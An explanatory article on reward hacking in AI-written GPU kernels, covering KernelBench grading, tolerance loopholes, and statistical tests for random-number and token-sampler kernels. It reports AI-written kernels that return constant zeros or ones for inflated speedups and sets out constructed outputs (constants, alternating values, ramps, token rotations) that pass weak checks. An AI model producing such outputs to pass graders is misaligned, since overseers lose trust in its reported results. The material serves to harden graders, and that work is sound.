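# Reward hacking in AI-written code: tests that pass without verifying the intended result, with GPU random-number kernels as the example

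## How AI-written code is graded and what reward hacking means

In AI-written code, reward hacking means scoring well with an automated grader without doing what the task required. The grader is a program that runs the submitted code, checks whether the output is right and, where speed matters, measures how long the code takes. A single training run for a code-writing model can produce tens of thousands of programs. Nobody reads them all, so most are checked only by the grader.

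GPU kernels are useful for studying reward hacking because wrong programs still pass even when the grader compares their output with a trusted answer.

### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI models run on. A kernel can simply add two lists of numbers, or it can fuse several neural-network operations into one so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to slow memory and read them back. Most AI researchers never write kernels because they work in PyTorch, a Python library where a matrix multiplication takes one line of code. PyTorch then calls a kernel that specialists have already tuned.

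A new operation or chip can go years without a kernel tuned for it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared five years after the Transformer, and adapting it to NVIDIA's Hopper chips took two years from the chips' release. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, roughly estimates in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that optimised kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

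A language model that wrote good kernels on demand would therefore be useful, although how much running time it would save depends on the workload. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, profiled seven workloads. They projected that AI-written kernels would save only 1.3% to 2.5% of total running time for transformers, which spend most of their time in library routines that are already close to optimal. For a recommender system, the projected saving was as high as 8.6%.

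The models have improved quickly. In February 2025, the best models wrote correct kernels that matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of tasks. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single-operation problems in tests by Agarwal and colleagues. When the researchers re-timed those kernels independently, 22 still beat the fastest PyTorch baseline.

### A grading run, step by step

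KernelBench is the standard benchmark for this skill. The original version, from February 2025, has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks.

Each task is a short Python file with a class named Model that carries out the operation in ordinary PyTorch. This class is the reference implementation, the trusted version that the grader compares with the new kernel. The file also has a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. In one task, the reference multiplies a 256 by 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 by 256 matrix. The language model receives the file and must return a new class, ModelNew, that gives the same output in less time. The language model may replace one operation or all of them, or change the algorithm.

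The grader compiles the new code, draws a random input, and runs Model and ModelNew on it. Then it compares the two outputs number by number. Write y for a number in the new output and y_ref for its counterpart in the reference output. The new number passes if

|y − y_ref| ≤ ε_abs + ε_rel · |y_ref|

where ε_abs is a fixed allowance and ε_rel is an allowance that grows with the size of the right answer. Every number in the output has to pass.

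Requiring exact equality would be too strict because computers store floating-point numbers with limited digits. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and a parallel program will rarely add them in the same order as the reference. The original KernelBench set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which made the benchmark, called this "a generous threshold" in its post *KernelBench* and chose it to leave room for lower precision and alternative algorithms. With those values, a reference output of 200 allows anything from 197.99 to 202.01, and a reference output of 0.001 allows about −0.009 to 0.011, which includes zero.

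The grader repeats the comparison on five random inputs, and a kernel counts as correct only if it passes on all five. To justify using only five, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels with both 5 and 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed on every input, 19 gave wrong values on every input, and the other 31 crashed, failed to compile or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so both tests gave the same results.

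That is decent evidence that five draws catch ordinary bugs. It is weaker evidence about anything else, because all the draws come from the same generator. A kernel that works only on the kind of input the generator produces would pass 100 times out of 100. The range of inputs can also be narrow. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard testing draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, so it never includes a negative input.

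A kernel that passes moves on to the clock. The grader runs each version three times to warm up, times 100 further runs, and divides the reference's mean time by the new kernel's. A speedup of 2 means that the new kernel took half as long. The benchmark's main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the reference:

fast_p = (1/N) · Σ 1[kernel i is correct and speedup_i > p]

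N is the number of tasks, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. fast_1 is the share of tasks with a correct kernel that runs faster than PyTorch, and fast_0 is the share with a correct kernel at any speed.

The Stanford group has since revised the benchmark. In Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, it enlarged the inputs because dozens of the original tasks finished so fast that the overhead of starting a kernel could dominate the measured time. The running time of the task for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The group also repaired or replaced many of the 43 tasks that METR had removed from its own version of the test, some of them because the correct outputs were about as small as the tolerance. It added an option to draw inputs from several distributions. The tolerances have also changed,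 and Agarwal and colleagues found them at 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for the less precise 16-bit formats.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined six graders, including KernelBench. All six run five trials, but their tolerances range from 0.00001 to 0.01, so the same kernel can pass one grader and fail another.

The procedure assumes that the same input always produces the same output, so KernelBench excludes operations such as dropout, which sets values to zero at random. A kernel that generates random samples needs a different kind of test.

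### What the score is for

The simplest use of the score is as a benchmark result, which people use to judge how good a model is. An error in the score then misleads people but doesn't change the model. The error may also go unnoticed. According to the KernelBench README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* page, the KernelBench team does not validate reported results, and users must do so themselves.

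Developers also use the score as a filter, asking a model for many kernels and keeping the fastest one that passes. With 100 attempts per task, Ouyang and colleagues raised the fast_1 score of the model DeepSeek-V3 on the operation-sequence tasks from 4% to 37%. But more attempts also give wrong programs more chances to pass. Suppose, hypothetically, that each attempt has a 1% chance of being wrong and passing anyway. Among 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such program is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the program is wrong because it skips work, it is probably also the fastest one that passes, in which case the developer keeps it.

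In reinforcement learning the score becomes the reward. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model in this way on 180 KernelBench tasks. Each kernel received the score

S = 0.3 · 1[correct] + (T_baseline / T_kernel) · 1[correct]

where the T's are running times. A kernel that fails gets 0, a correct kernel exactly as fast as PyTorch gets 1.3, and a correct kernel twice as fast gets 2.3. The final run graded 512 kernels at each of 40 training steps, about 20,000 in all.

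On 100 tasks that the model had not seen in training, the method raised the share with at least one correct kernel among 16 parallel attempts from 56% to 82%, and the average success rate of a single attempt from 11% to 46%. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct kernels by a similar amount, 33.3 percentage points.

In the formula, though, "correct" can only mean "accepted by the grader". A kernel that returned nonsense, passed the comparison and finished in a hundredth of the baseline time would earn 100.3, far more than any working kernel is likely to. To guard against this, Baronio and colleagues ran rule-based checks for cheating before the comparison. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a further precaution, a reward that caps unusually high speedups. With the cap, a wrong kernel that passes cannot earn more than an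 excellent one, but it can still earn as much.

### Test oracles and what a passing test shows

In software testing, a test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong for a given input. Often the tester has no independent way to know what the program should have returned, so somebody has to check the outputs by hand.

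In KernelBench, the oracle that determines whether a kernel's output is correct consists of a reference implementation, an input generator and a tolerance. The reference gives the right answer for any input, but the test compares outputs only on the inputs that are generated, and the tolerance sets how close the kernel's output must be to the reference's.

Barr and colleagues judge an oracle D against an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right verdict. D is sound if everything it accepts is right, or D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is complete if it accepts everything that is right, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). In general an oracle cannot be both. An unsound oracle can produce a false accept, which means it counts a wrong program as correct. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the term "miss" for this error and "false alarm" for the opposite one, failing a correct program. A tighter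 tolerance reduces misses by catching more wrong kernels, but it adds false alarms by rejecting kernels that differ from the reference only by rounding.

The easiest false accepts to understand involve degenerate output, which is produced with little or none of the required computation. Examples include a constant, a block of zeros, or whatever was already in memory before the kernel ran.

How can such a thing pass? A correct kernel matches the reference on every valid input. It follows that it matches on the five inputs in the test, so a correct kernel passes, rounding aside. Nothing follows in the other direction. The test checks a finite set of consequences of the intended behaviour, and a great many unintended programs share those consequences. Passing is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. Ouyang and colleagues concede the point in an appendix, where they note that no general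 procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and that random testing is the usual approximation. (This rules out a method that works for every pair of programs. A proof about one particular kernel may still be possible.)

A made-up example shows the gap at its smallest. This function divides a whole between two people in proportion to two positive amounts:

```python
def shares(a, b):
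    total = a + b
    return a / total, b / total
```

A tester might check on random inputs that the two shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as they must. The function passes, but so does one that ignores a and b and always returns (0.5, 0.5). Testing more random inputs wouldn't catch it, because its output has both properties whatever the input is.

Comparing the output with a reference fixes this test if the inputs vary enough. For a = 3 and b = 1, the right answer is (0.75, 0.25), so a constant output of 0.5 for both shares is far outside any sensible tolerance. But if the generator draws both amounts between 0.99 and 1.01, the true shares stay between 0.495 and 0.505. KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of about 0.015 on numbers of that size, so the constant output passes every time, even against a trusted reference.

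An AI model that submits the constant and gets the score is reward hacking in the basic sense, which means scoring well on the measured objective without producing the intended result. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels in real AI software, defines the term in nearly the same way for kernel generation but emphasizes loopholes in the evaluation. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) counts reward hacking as a major failure mode when reinforcement learning rewards speed. The loophole can also be in the timing, in which case the output may be correct and only the speedup is false. Researchers disagree on whether the term should cover a program that passes because of an honest mistake.

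## Random-number kernels: testing output that is supposed to vary

Some kernels should give different output on each run, even with the same input. A random generator fills an array with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dropout kernel sets each input number to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. Developers use dropout in training because it forces a neural network to perform well with part of its input missing, as Triton's *Low-Memory Dropout* explains. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and a token sampler draws the next token of the text according to those probabilities.

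### Why element-wise comparison fails

KernelBench's number-by-number comparison is invalid for samplers because their output varies from run to run, as Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashInfer-Bench*, a benchmark for the kernels that run language models.

If the reference and the new kernel independently generate correct uniform random numbers, a pair of corresponding numbers agrees within KernelBench's original tolerances about 3% of the time. Every pair has to agree, so the chance that an array of ten numbers passes is below one in a quadrillion.

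A kernel that always returns 0.5 also matches the reference on about 3% of the numbers, and it scores better than a correct kernel by other measures. Its mean squared difference from the reference is 1/12, compared with 1/6 for a correct independent generator. Loosening the tolerance makes the test worse. With an absolute tolerance of 0.5, the constant always passes, but a correct generator matches on only 75% of the numbers.

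Token samplers have the same problem. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two independent, correct samplers agree 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54). A kernel that always returns the most likely token agrees with a correct sampler 70% of the time. In general, Σp_i² never exceeds the largest p_i, so such a kernel agrees with a correct sampler at least as often as a second correct sampler would.

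KernelBench generally excludes random operations, but at least two of its tasks contain dropout. Programs also use random numbers to set a network's initial weights. To give the reference and the new program the same weights, KernelBench uses a fixed seed, the number that determines a pseudorandom generator's sequence. *KernelZero* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write kernels, points out that this works only if both programs draw random numbers in the same order. Its grader, Keck, therefore ensures that the weights themselves are identical. A shared seed would have the same problem with dropout, because a fused kernel that draws its numbers in a different order zeroes different elements.

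In the two dropout tasks, however, the seed makes no difference to the right answer. One task applies a 3D convolution and a normalisation, caps every number at a constant, clamps the result to a range, and then applies dropout. The cap and the clamp together turn every number into 0, and dropout leaves zeros as zeros. In KernelBench-Evo's *2.83. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization and Post-Processing*, an AI-written kernel skips these steps and fills the output with zeros, for a listed score of 21.03x. The kernel accepts the clamp limits and the dropout probability as arguments but ignores them, so it would be wrong for other limits.

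The second task ends in a softmax, which rescales a row of numbers so that they add up to 1. Each row here has only one number, so the output is always 1. The AI-written kernel in KernelBench-Evo's *2.66. Matrix Multiplication, Dropout, Mean and Softmax* writes ones and scores 7.29x. In both cases the constant is the correct output, and the task is at fault. The constant generators and samplers in the rest of this section are constructed examples, not AI submissions.

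Running dropout in evaluation mode, where p is 0, would make element-wise comparison valid again, but would also let a kernel with no dropout code pass. To test the random part, a grader can require the exact numbers that a known generator produces from a known seed, or check whether the output has the right distribution.

### Reproducing a generator from its seed

A pseudorandom generator is deterministic, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. Many older generators update an internal state with every draw, so a program normally has to step through all the earlier numbers to get the millionth. This is awkward on a GPU, where thousands of threads need numbers at once.

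A counter-based generator avoids this by computing each number directly:

output = f(key, counter)

The key usually comes from the seed, and the counter gives the position in the sequence. To get the millionth number, a thread evaluates f at counter 1,000,000 without computing the others.

Philox is a widely used generator of this kind. The version called Philox4x32-10 takes a counter of four 32-bit words (c0, c1, c2, c3) and a key of two (k0, k1), and scrambles them in ten rounds. Each round replaces the four words with

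(hi(M1·c2) ⊕ c1 ⊕ k0, lo(M1·c2), hi(M0·c0) ⊕ c3 ⊕ k1, lo(M0·c0))

M0 and M1 are fixed constants, hi and lo are the upper and lower halves of a 64-bit product, and ⊕ is exclusive or, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The key words increase by fixed amounts between rounds. The output is the four words after the tenth round.

All of this is integer arithmetic, so there is no rounding, and a correct kernel gives the same bits on any chip. The tolerance can be zero. In a known-answer test, the grader supplies a key and a counter for which it already has the correct output, then checks that every bit matches. A kernel that returns a constant fails almost immediately. A kernel could still pass by storing the answers for keys its author had seen, so the grader should use new ones.

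Dropout can work the same way. A dropout routine hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, calls Philox with the seed, an element's row and column, and an offset. Anyone with those values can recompute which elements the kernel should have dropped. If the grader feeds in an array of ones, the dropped elements appear as zeros in the output.

Exact matching rejects correct kernels that make different implementation choices. The output depends not only on the seed but also on how the seed becomes a key, which counter belongs to which element, and how the random bits determine whether to drop the element. The routine on Hugging Face compares the random bits with an 8-bit threshold. Another kernel could run the same generator with the same seed, compare all 32 bits, and drop different elements while still being correct.

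FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models, has two sampling modes, and an exact-output test written for one would fail on the other. In the default mode, a row's random numbers depend on its position in the batch (the group of inputs that a kernel processes together), so moving a request to another row can change its token. In the batch-invariant mode, the token depends only on the row's values, seed and offset. Even with the same seed, the two modes use different random numbers at every position.

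The sampling method also matters. Inverse-CDF sampling, a common method, divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as wide as the token's probability, and returns the token whose segment contains a random number. The Gumbel method adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and returns the token with the highest total. Both draw from the right distribution, but inverse-CDF sampling uses one random number per draw, while the Gumbel method uses one for each candidate token. vLLM, a program for serving language models, switches from FlashInfer to a PyTorch sampler when a request has its own random generator or doesn't need tokens filtered.

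Even two inverse-CDF kernels given the same random numbers can choose different tokens, because they may add up the probabilities in a different order and rounding then shifts the boundaries between tokens. If each boundary in a vocabulary of 128,000 equally likely tokens moves by 0.0000001, about 1.3% of random numbers will land between an old boundary and a new one and so give a different token. FlashInfer's batch-invariant mode prevents this by also fixing the order of the additions. Reproducibility in ordinary PyTorch code is more limited, and the steps in PyTorch's documentation apply to a specific platform, device and release.

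Exact tests therefore suit tasks that specify the whole procedure. If the task is only to sample from a distribution, the grader has to accept any correct method, so it needs statistical tests.

### A ladder of tests for uniform numbers

One example is a kernel that should return 10,000 random numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1). That distribution has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, or about 0.0833.

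The easiest tests check an array's shape, range and mean. An array filled with 0.5 passes all three, and its mean is exactly right, while a correct generator's mean is typically off by about 0.003.

Checking the variance catches the constant, whose variance is 0. But a kernel can still pass by alternating between two values equally far from 0.5. If that distance is a, the variance is a², so matching the target variance of 1/12 requires a = √(1/12) ≈ 0.289. Alternating between 0.211 and 0.789 gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0835. The error of 0.0002 is well within the ordinary variation of a correct generator, about 0.0007.

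Checking more moments (averages of higher powers) doesn't solve the problem, because a kernel with a small set of possible outputs can match however many the grader checks. The two values also give the right third moment, because they are the points used in two-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method for computing integrals from a few values. With m points and suitable weights, the method gets the first 2m − 1 moments right. For example, a kernel that returns 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 in the ratio 5:8:5 has the right first five moments, apart from rounding.

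The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the whole distribution. For every x between 0 and 1, it compares the share of outputs at or below x with the share that there should be, which for uniform numbers is x itself. The test statistic D is the largest gap:

D = max |F_n(x) − x|

F_n(x) is the observed share. For 10,000 numbers, the usual 5% test rejects a kernel if D is above about 0.0136. The alternating kernel has a D of 0.289, so it fails.

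A kernel that returns the evenly spaced values 0.00005, 0.00015, 0.00025 and so on up to 0.99995 passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for uniformity, although its output isn't random. The test measures D, the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the output and that of a uniform distribution. For these 10,000 numbers, D is 0.00005, the smallest value possible, while a correct generator's D averages about 0.009. A grader could also reject a D that is too small, but the usual test rejects only large values.

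The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores the order of the numbers, but tests of order can detect the ramp. Each number in the ramp is nearly equal to the next, so the correlation between neighbours is almost 1, while a correct generator's would be within a few hundredths of 0. Another test of order groups the output into 5,000 separate pairs of neighbours and uses each pair as coordinates on a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell should receive about 50 pairs, but the ramp puts 500 in each of the ten diagonal cells and none in the others. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the cells, is 45,000. For a correct generator it would be about 99, give or take 14.

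A kernel that returns the ramp's numbers in a fixed, well-scrambled order can also pass these tests. The grader has to change the seed to catch it.

| Kernel | Mean | Variance | D | Correlation between neighbours | Changes with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined | no |
| Alternating 0.211 and 0.789 | 0.5 | 0.0835 | 0.289 | −1 | no |
| Ramp | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.00005 | about 1 | no |
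| Ramp, scrambled once | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.00005 | about 0 | no |
| Correct generator (typical) | 0.5 ± 0.003 | 0.0833 ± 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0 ± 0.01 | yes |

The correlation is undefined for constant output because calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Most numerical libraries return NaN ("not a number") for that division, and the comparison NaN > 0.03 is false. A grader that rejects a kernel only when the correlation is above 0.03 would therefore accept constant output.

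A seed test should check that the same seed gives the same numbers and that different seeds give different ones. A kernel could still pass by storing one list of good random numbers, adding an amount that depends on the seed, and wrapping any result above 1 back into the range 0 to 1. Its output would change with the seed and look uniform every time. But the difference between the outputs for two seeds, wrapped in the same way, would be the same at every position, so a grader can catch the kernel by checking that difference.

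A fixed sequence can be acceptable, since Philox also gives a fixed sequence for each key. Users need the sequences to behave as if independent of one another and the numbers within each one to show no usable pattern. A formal specification of a sampler can state such a requirement directly, but statistical tests check only some of its consequences.

Statistical tests also miss rare errors. A common way to make a uniform number is to divide a 32-bit random integer by 2³². In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the largest 128 integers round up and give exactly 1.0, which is outside the allowed range. This happens about once in 34 million draws, so a test with 10,000 numbers has only a 0.03% chance of drawing a 1.0.

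Correct kernels sometimes fail by chance. If a grader runs five independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and requires all five to pass, it rejects a correct kernel 4.9% of the time.

A check for identical output on repeated runs can make testing less reliable, because it passes a kernel that returns a constant and fails a sampler that correctly draws new numbers on each run. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes how a company that works on AI-written kernels added such a check after a fused kernel containing dropout passed while reading garbage.

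### Testing a token sampler

A token sampler returns integer token IDs, so a grader can count how often each token comes up. Developers often restrict the choice to likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Xing and colleagues test both the restriction and the frequencies. The grader first works out which tokens the kernel may return and records this in a mask M, where M_i is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. It then rescales the allowed probabilities so that they add up to 1:

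q_i = p_i M_i / Σ p_j M_j

The grader runs the kernel many times. If the kernel ever returns a token outside the mask, it fails at once. Otherwise the grader calculates the share f_i of draws that gave each token and compares these shares with the right probabilities. The measure is total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ Σ |f_i − q_i|

A TVD of 0 means the frequencies are exactly right, and a TVD of 1 means the two distributions have no token in common. The researchers chose TVD because it limits the error for any set of tokens. If the TVD is 0.05, no set comes up more than 5 percentage points too often or too rarely.

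Now suppose a kernel ignores the random numbers and always returns token j. Then f_j is 1 and every other f_i is 0. Token j contributes 1 − q_j to the sum. The other tokens contribute their own probabilities, which also add up to 1 − q_j. So

TVD = ½ [(1 − q_j) + (1 − q_j)] = 1 − q_j

With no mask, q_j equals p_j. On a flat distribution over 128,000 tokens, the TVD is 0.99999 and the constant kernel fails. But if the model assigns token j a probability p_j of 0.97, the TVD is 0.03 and the kernel passes at a threshold of 0.05. The mask doesn't help catch it, because the most likely token is always allowed.

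The default threshold in FlashInfer-Bench's documentation is 0.2, so a kernel that always returns the same token passes whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.8. Masks make this easier by raising the probabilities of the tokens they keep. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and the next one 0.1. Top-p sampling at 0.65 keeps only these two, which raises the most likely token's probability to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A kernel that always returns that token would therefore pass with the mask, though it would fail without it.

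A kernel that always returns the most likely token in each row could pass in the same way on many different inputs. Xing and colleagues make their sampler tests realistic by using probability distributions recorded from language models run on real prompts. Whether such a test catches this kernel depends on whether the recordings include rows where the probability is spread across several tokens.

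The obvious remedy is a lower threshold, but sampling noise limits how low it can go. Even a correct sampler won't produce every token exactly as often as it should. For V equally likely tokens and n draws, the expected error in one token's frequency is about √(2/(πnV)). Adding these errors over V tokens and halving the total gives

expected TVD ≈ √(V / 2πn)

For 128,000 tokens and 500,000 draws, the expected noise is about 0.20. A correct sampler would therefore pass or fail at the default threshold largely by chance, and it would always fail at a threshold of 0.05. Reducing the expected noise to 0.05 would take about 8 million draws.

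The noise is much smaller when only a few tokens are likely. With 50 equally likely tokens, 500,000 draws give an expected TVD of about 0.004, and the grader could safely use a threshold far below 0.2. A single threshold is too strict for flat distributions and too lenient for peaked ones. A better grader would set a threshold for each distribution, for example by simulating a correct sampler and measuring how much its TVD varies.

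### The pooled-frequency flaw and its repair

Samplers usually process many requests at once, with a row of probabilities for each. FlashInfer-Bench's original code counted the tokens from all the rows together. In October 2025, zanderjiang (2025), a collaborator on the project, described this as a vulnerability and proposed a fix in pull request 104.

In a constructed example, four rows each have four equally likely tokens, and the kernel always returns token 1 for row 1, token 2 for row 2, and so on. The output isn't random, but each token makes up a quarter of the whole batch, as it should, so the pooled TVD is 0. The TVD for each row separately is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because the kernel always returns a single token that should have a probability of 0.25.

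Pooling can also hide an ordinary programming error. If a kernel mixes up its rows and samples each request's token from another request's probabilities, every user may get text meant for someone else, but the pooled frequencies stay the same because the batch still contains the same set of distributions.

The repaired test calculates a TVD for each row and uses the largest. A kernel that always returns the most likely token then fails if any row in the batch has a flat enough probability distribution.

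To save time, the new code repeats the batch until it has about 10,000 rows and sends them all to the kernel in one call. It makes enough calls to reach 500,000 draws in total, but the original rows share these draws, so with a batch of 64, each row gets only about 8,000. On a flat distribution over 128,000 tokens, most tokens would then never come up, and a correct sampler would have a TVD of about 0.94. Under the worst-row rule, one such row is enough to reject the kernel.

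Automated reviewers found two bugs in zanderjiang's repair. A batch of more than 10,000 rows would be repeated zero times, which would crash the test. And if a kernel returned one number for a whole batch, the code would count it as a sample for the first row instead of reporting an error.

### What per-row frequencies still miss

A kernel can return every token at the right frequency in every row and still not be random. For four equally likely tokens, it could return 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Over any multiple of four draws, the TVD is exactly 0, which is lower than a correct sampler would normally produce. The same method works for unequal probabilities if the likelier tokens take more places in the rotation. The kernel doesn't need to store its place in the rotation between calls, because the repaired grader repeats the batch thousands of times within one call and the kernel can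 choose each token from the row's position.

To detect a rotation, the grader must check the order of the tokens. With four equally likely tokens, a correct sampler repeats the previous token a quarter of the time, but a rotation never does.

Rows can also depend on one another. Suppose a kernel draws one random number and uses it for every row in a batch. Each row will produce tokens at the right frequencies over many calls, but rows with the same prompt will always get the same token, so a developer who asks for 16 different answers to a question will get 16 copies of one answer. FlashInfer's batch-invariant mode guards against this by reporting an error if several rows would share a key, and therefore a random number.

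The repeated batches in the repaired test would catch some kernels of this type. If all 10,000 rows in a call share a random number, every copy of a row returns the same token, so 50 calls provide only 50 independent draws. On a distribution spread over hundreds of tokens, the TVD would be far above 0.2. With four equally likely tokens, it would average about 0.10, so the kernel would usually pass. If the kernel drew a new number for each copy of the batch and shared it only among the rows of that copy, the test would miss the problem altogether.

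A test from the Apache Software Foundation for FlashInfer's sampler shows how badly a frequency test can handle shared numbers. It uses ten identical rows with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and draws 1,000 tokens for each. Every frequency must be within 0.02 plus 5% of the right probability. For a single row, a correct sampler has roughly a 7% chance of missing at least one of these limits. With ten independent rows, it fails about half the time. If the rows share their random numbers, however, they all have the same frequencies, so there is only one chance to fail instead of ten. The faulty kernel would pass about 93% of the time, far more often than the correct one. (The test is marked to be skipped by default because it needs a special setup.)

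Comparing pairs of rows would expose the fault. Two independent rows with these probabilities should return the same token in 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 22% of calls, but rows that share a random number match every time.

FlashInfer had a seed bug that checking token frequencies would not have caught. Users could supply a separate seed for each row, but the library applied the first row's seed to all of them. Each row's frequencies could still be correct, because the default mode also uses the row's position, which gave the rows different random numbers. A direct test would repeat the call several times, each time changing only the seed of one row other than the first. That row's tokens should sometimes change, and the tokens in the other rows should stay the same.

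## Constant and near-constant answers that fall within the tolerance

Most kernels are deterministic, so a grader can compare their output with a reference, and a constant ought to fail at once. Often it doesn't. In February 2025 METR reviewed the 250 tasks of the original KernelBench and dropped 45 of them, in many cases because a program could pass while hardly using its input. (The KernelBench team puts the number at 43.)

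A constant can pass for three reasons, which can be told apart by what would make it fail. If the right answer really is constant, nothing would. If the right answer varies but is so small that the tolerance covers both it and zero, a tighter tolerance would. If the right answer varies a great deal in general but hardly at all on the grader's inputs, because they are too few or too alike, only different inputs would.

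METR removed three kinds of task. In the first, all outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can be large relative to the result. In the second, outputs barely changed from one random seed to another, so a program could store an old answer and return it again. In the third, outputs were too uniform along an axis of the array, which makes a task unrealistically easy to speed up. METR made some tasks usable by varying the network's weights, and warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed.

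### Right answers that really are constant

One of METR's examples is mean(softmax(x)). For a row of n numbers, softmax gives

softmax(x)_i = e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

The mean is the sum divided by n, and the sum is always 1, so

mean(softmax(x)) = 1/n

For a row of 1,000 finite numbers, the answer is always 0.001, so a kernel that writes 0.001 without reading x is correct.

The algebra is valid, and an engineer who found this line in working software should make the same simplification. But the task was meant to measure how well a model can write a fast softmax and a fast average. The program contains neither, so the result is useless as evidence of skill at writing kernels. The size of the speedup is also nearly arbitrary. The reference has to read the whole input and the shortcut reads none of it, so on large inputs, doubling the row length roughly doubles the speedup with the same code.

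Some algebraic shortcuts still compute the output from the input. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference code performs a full matrix multiplication. An AI-written kernel gets the same result by multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, and it runs 51 times faster. The researchers also count this task as contaminated, because most of the gain comes from a poor baseline. However, the kernel reads all its input, and a wrong version would fail the test.

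### Right answers smaller than the tolerance

Softmax without the mean isn't constant, but its outputs shrink as the row gets longer, because they still have to add up to 1. Under KernelBench's rule, an output of 0 passes whenever

|y_ref| ≤ ε_abs + ε_rel · |y_ref|, or |y_ref| ≤ ε_abs / (1 − ε_rel)

With both tolerances at 0.01, the limit is 0.0101. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the largest softmax output in a long row of n values is about 1.58/n, so an all-zero answer passes once the row has more than roughly 160 values. Tolerances of 0.0001, which KernelBench later adopted for 32-bit numbers, raise that length to about 16,000.

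Some tasks have far longer rows. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examines a KernelBench softmax over 393,216 numbers, where the average output is 0.0000025 and the tolerance of 0.01 is 4,000 times larger. A kernel that returns all zeros passes every official trial. It would also pass with a tolerance of 0.0001, since the largest output is about 0.000004.

Taking the logarithm of the same softmax removes most of the problem, because an output of 0.0000025 becomes about −13, which differs from zero by more than any sensible tolerance. Du and colleagues planted small faults in working kernels and counted the ones that tests missed because of the tolerance. They found 28 in softmax and 9 in log-softmax, although the two kernels have the same structure.

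Other ordinary operations have small outputs. If an array has a million numbers, dividing it by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) leaves a typical entry of 0.001. Lange and colleagues flagged this task in the original KernelBench, along with softmax and a similar normalisation, because their outputs fall within ±0.01. Deleting such tasks removes flawed tests but makes the benchmark less like real work, and the tolerance is the underlying problem.

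KernelBench's wide tolerance leaves room for low-precision formats, and *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a benchmark covering several kinds of chip, copies it partly for that reason. Low precision is a better reason for a generous relative tolerance than for a generous absolute one, because rounding error in those formats mostly grows with the size of the number. A generous absolute tolerance matters mainly when large terms cancel and leave a small remainder, which can't happen in the sum inside a softmax because every term is positive.

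### Inputs that hide the variation

METR's other example is relu(x−2), which is zero unless x is above 2. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists both this function and mean(softmax(x)) as insensitive to uniform random inputs. No input changes mean(softmax(x)), whereas relu(x−2) gives 1 for an input of 3. A generator that draws numbers between 0 and 1 will never produce that input.

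Neither a tighter tolerance nor more draws from the same generator would help. For the same reason, as Du and colleagues point out, a kernel can leave out a ReLU applied directly to such inputs, which contain no negative numbers.

If x follows a standard normal distribution, 2.3% of its values exceed 2, so an output of all zeros will fail the test on an array of 200 numbers about 99% of the time. In a longer chain of operations, though, x is the output of an earlier layer, which may almost never produce a value above 2 even when the network's inputs are varied.

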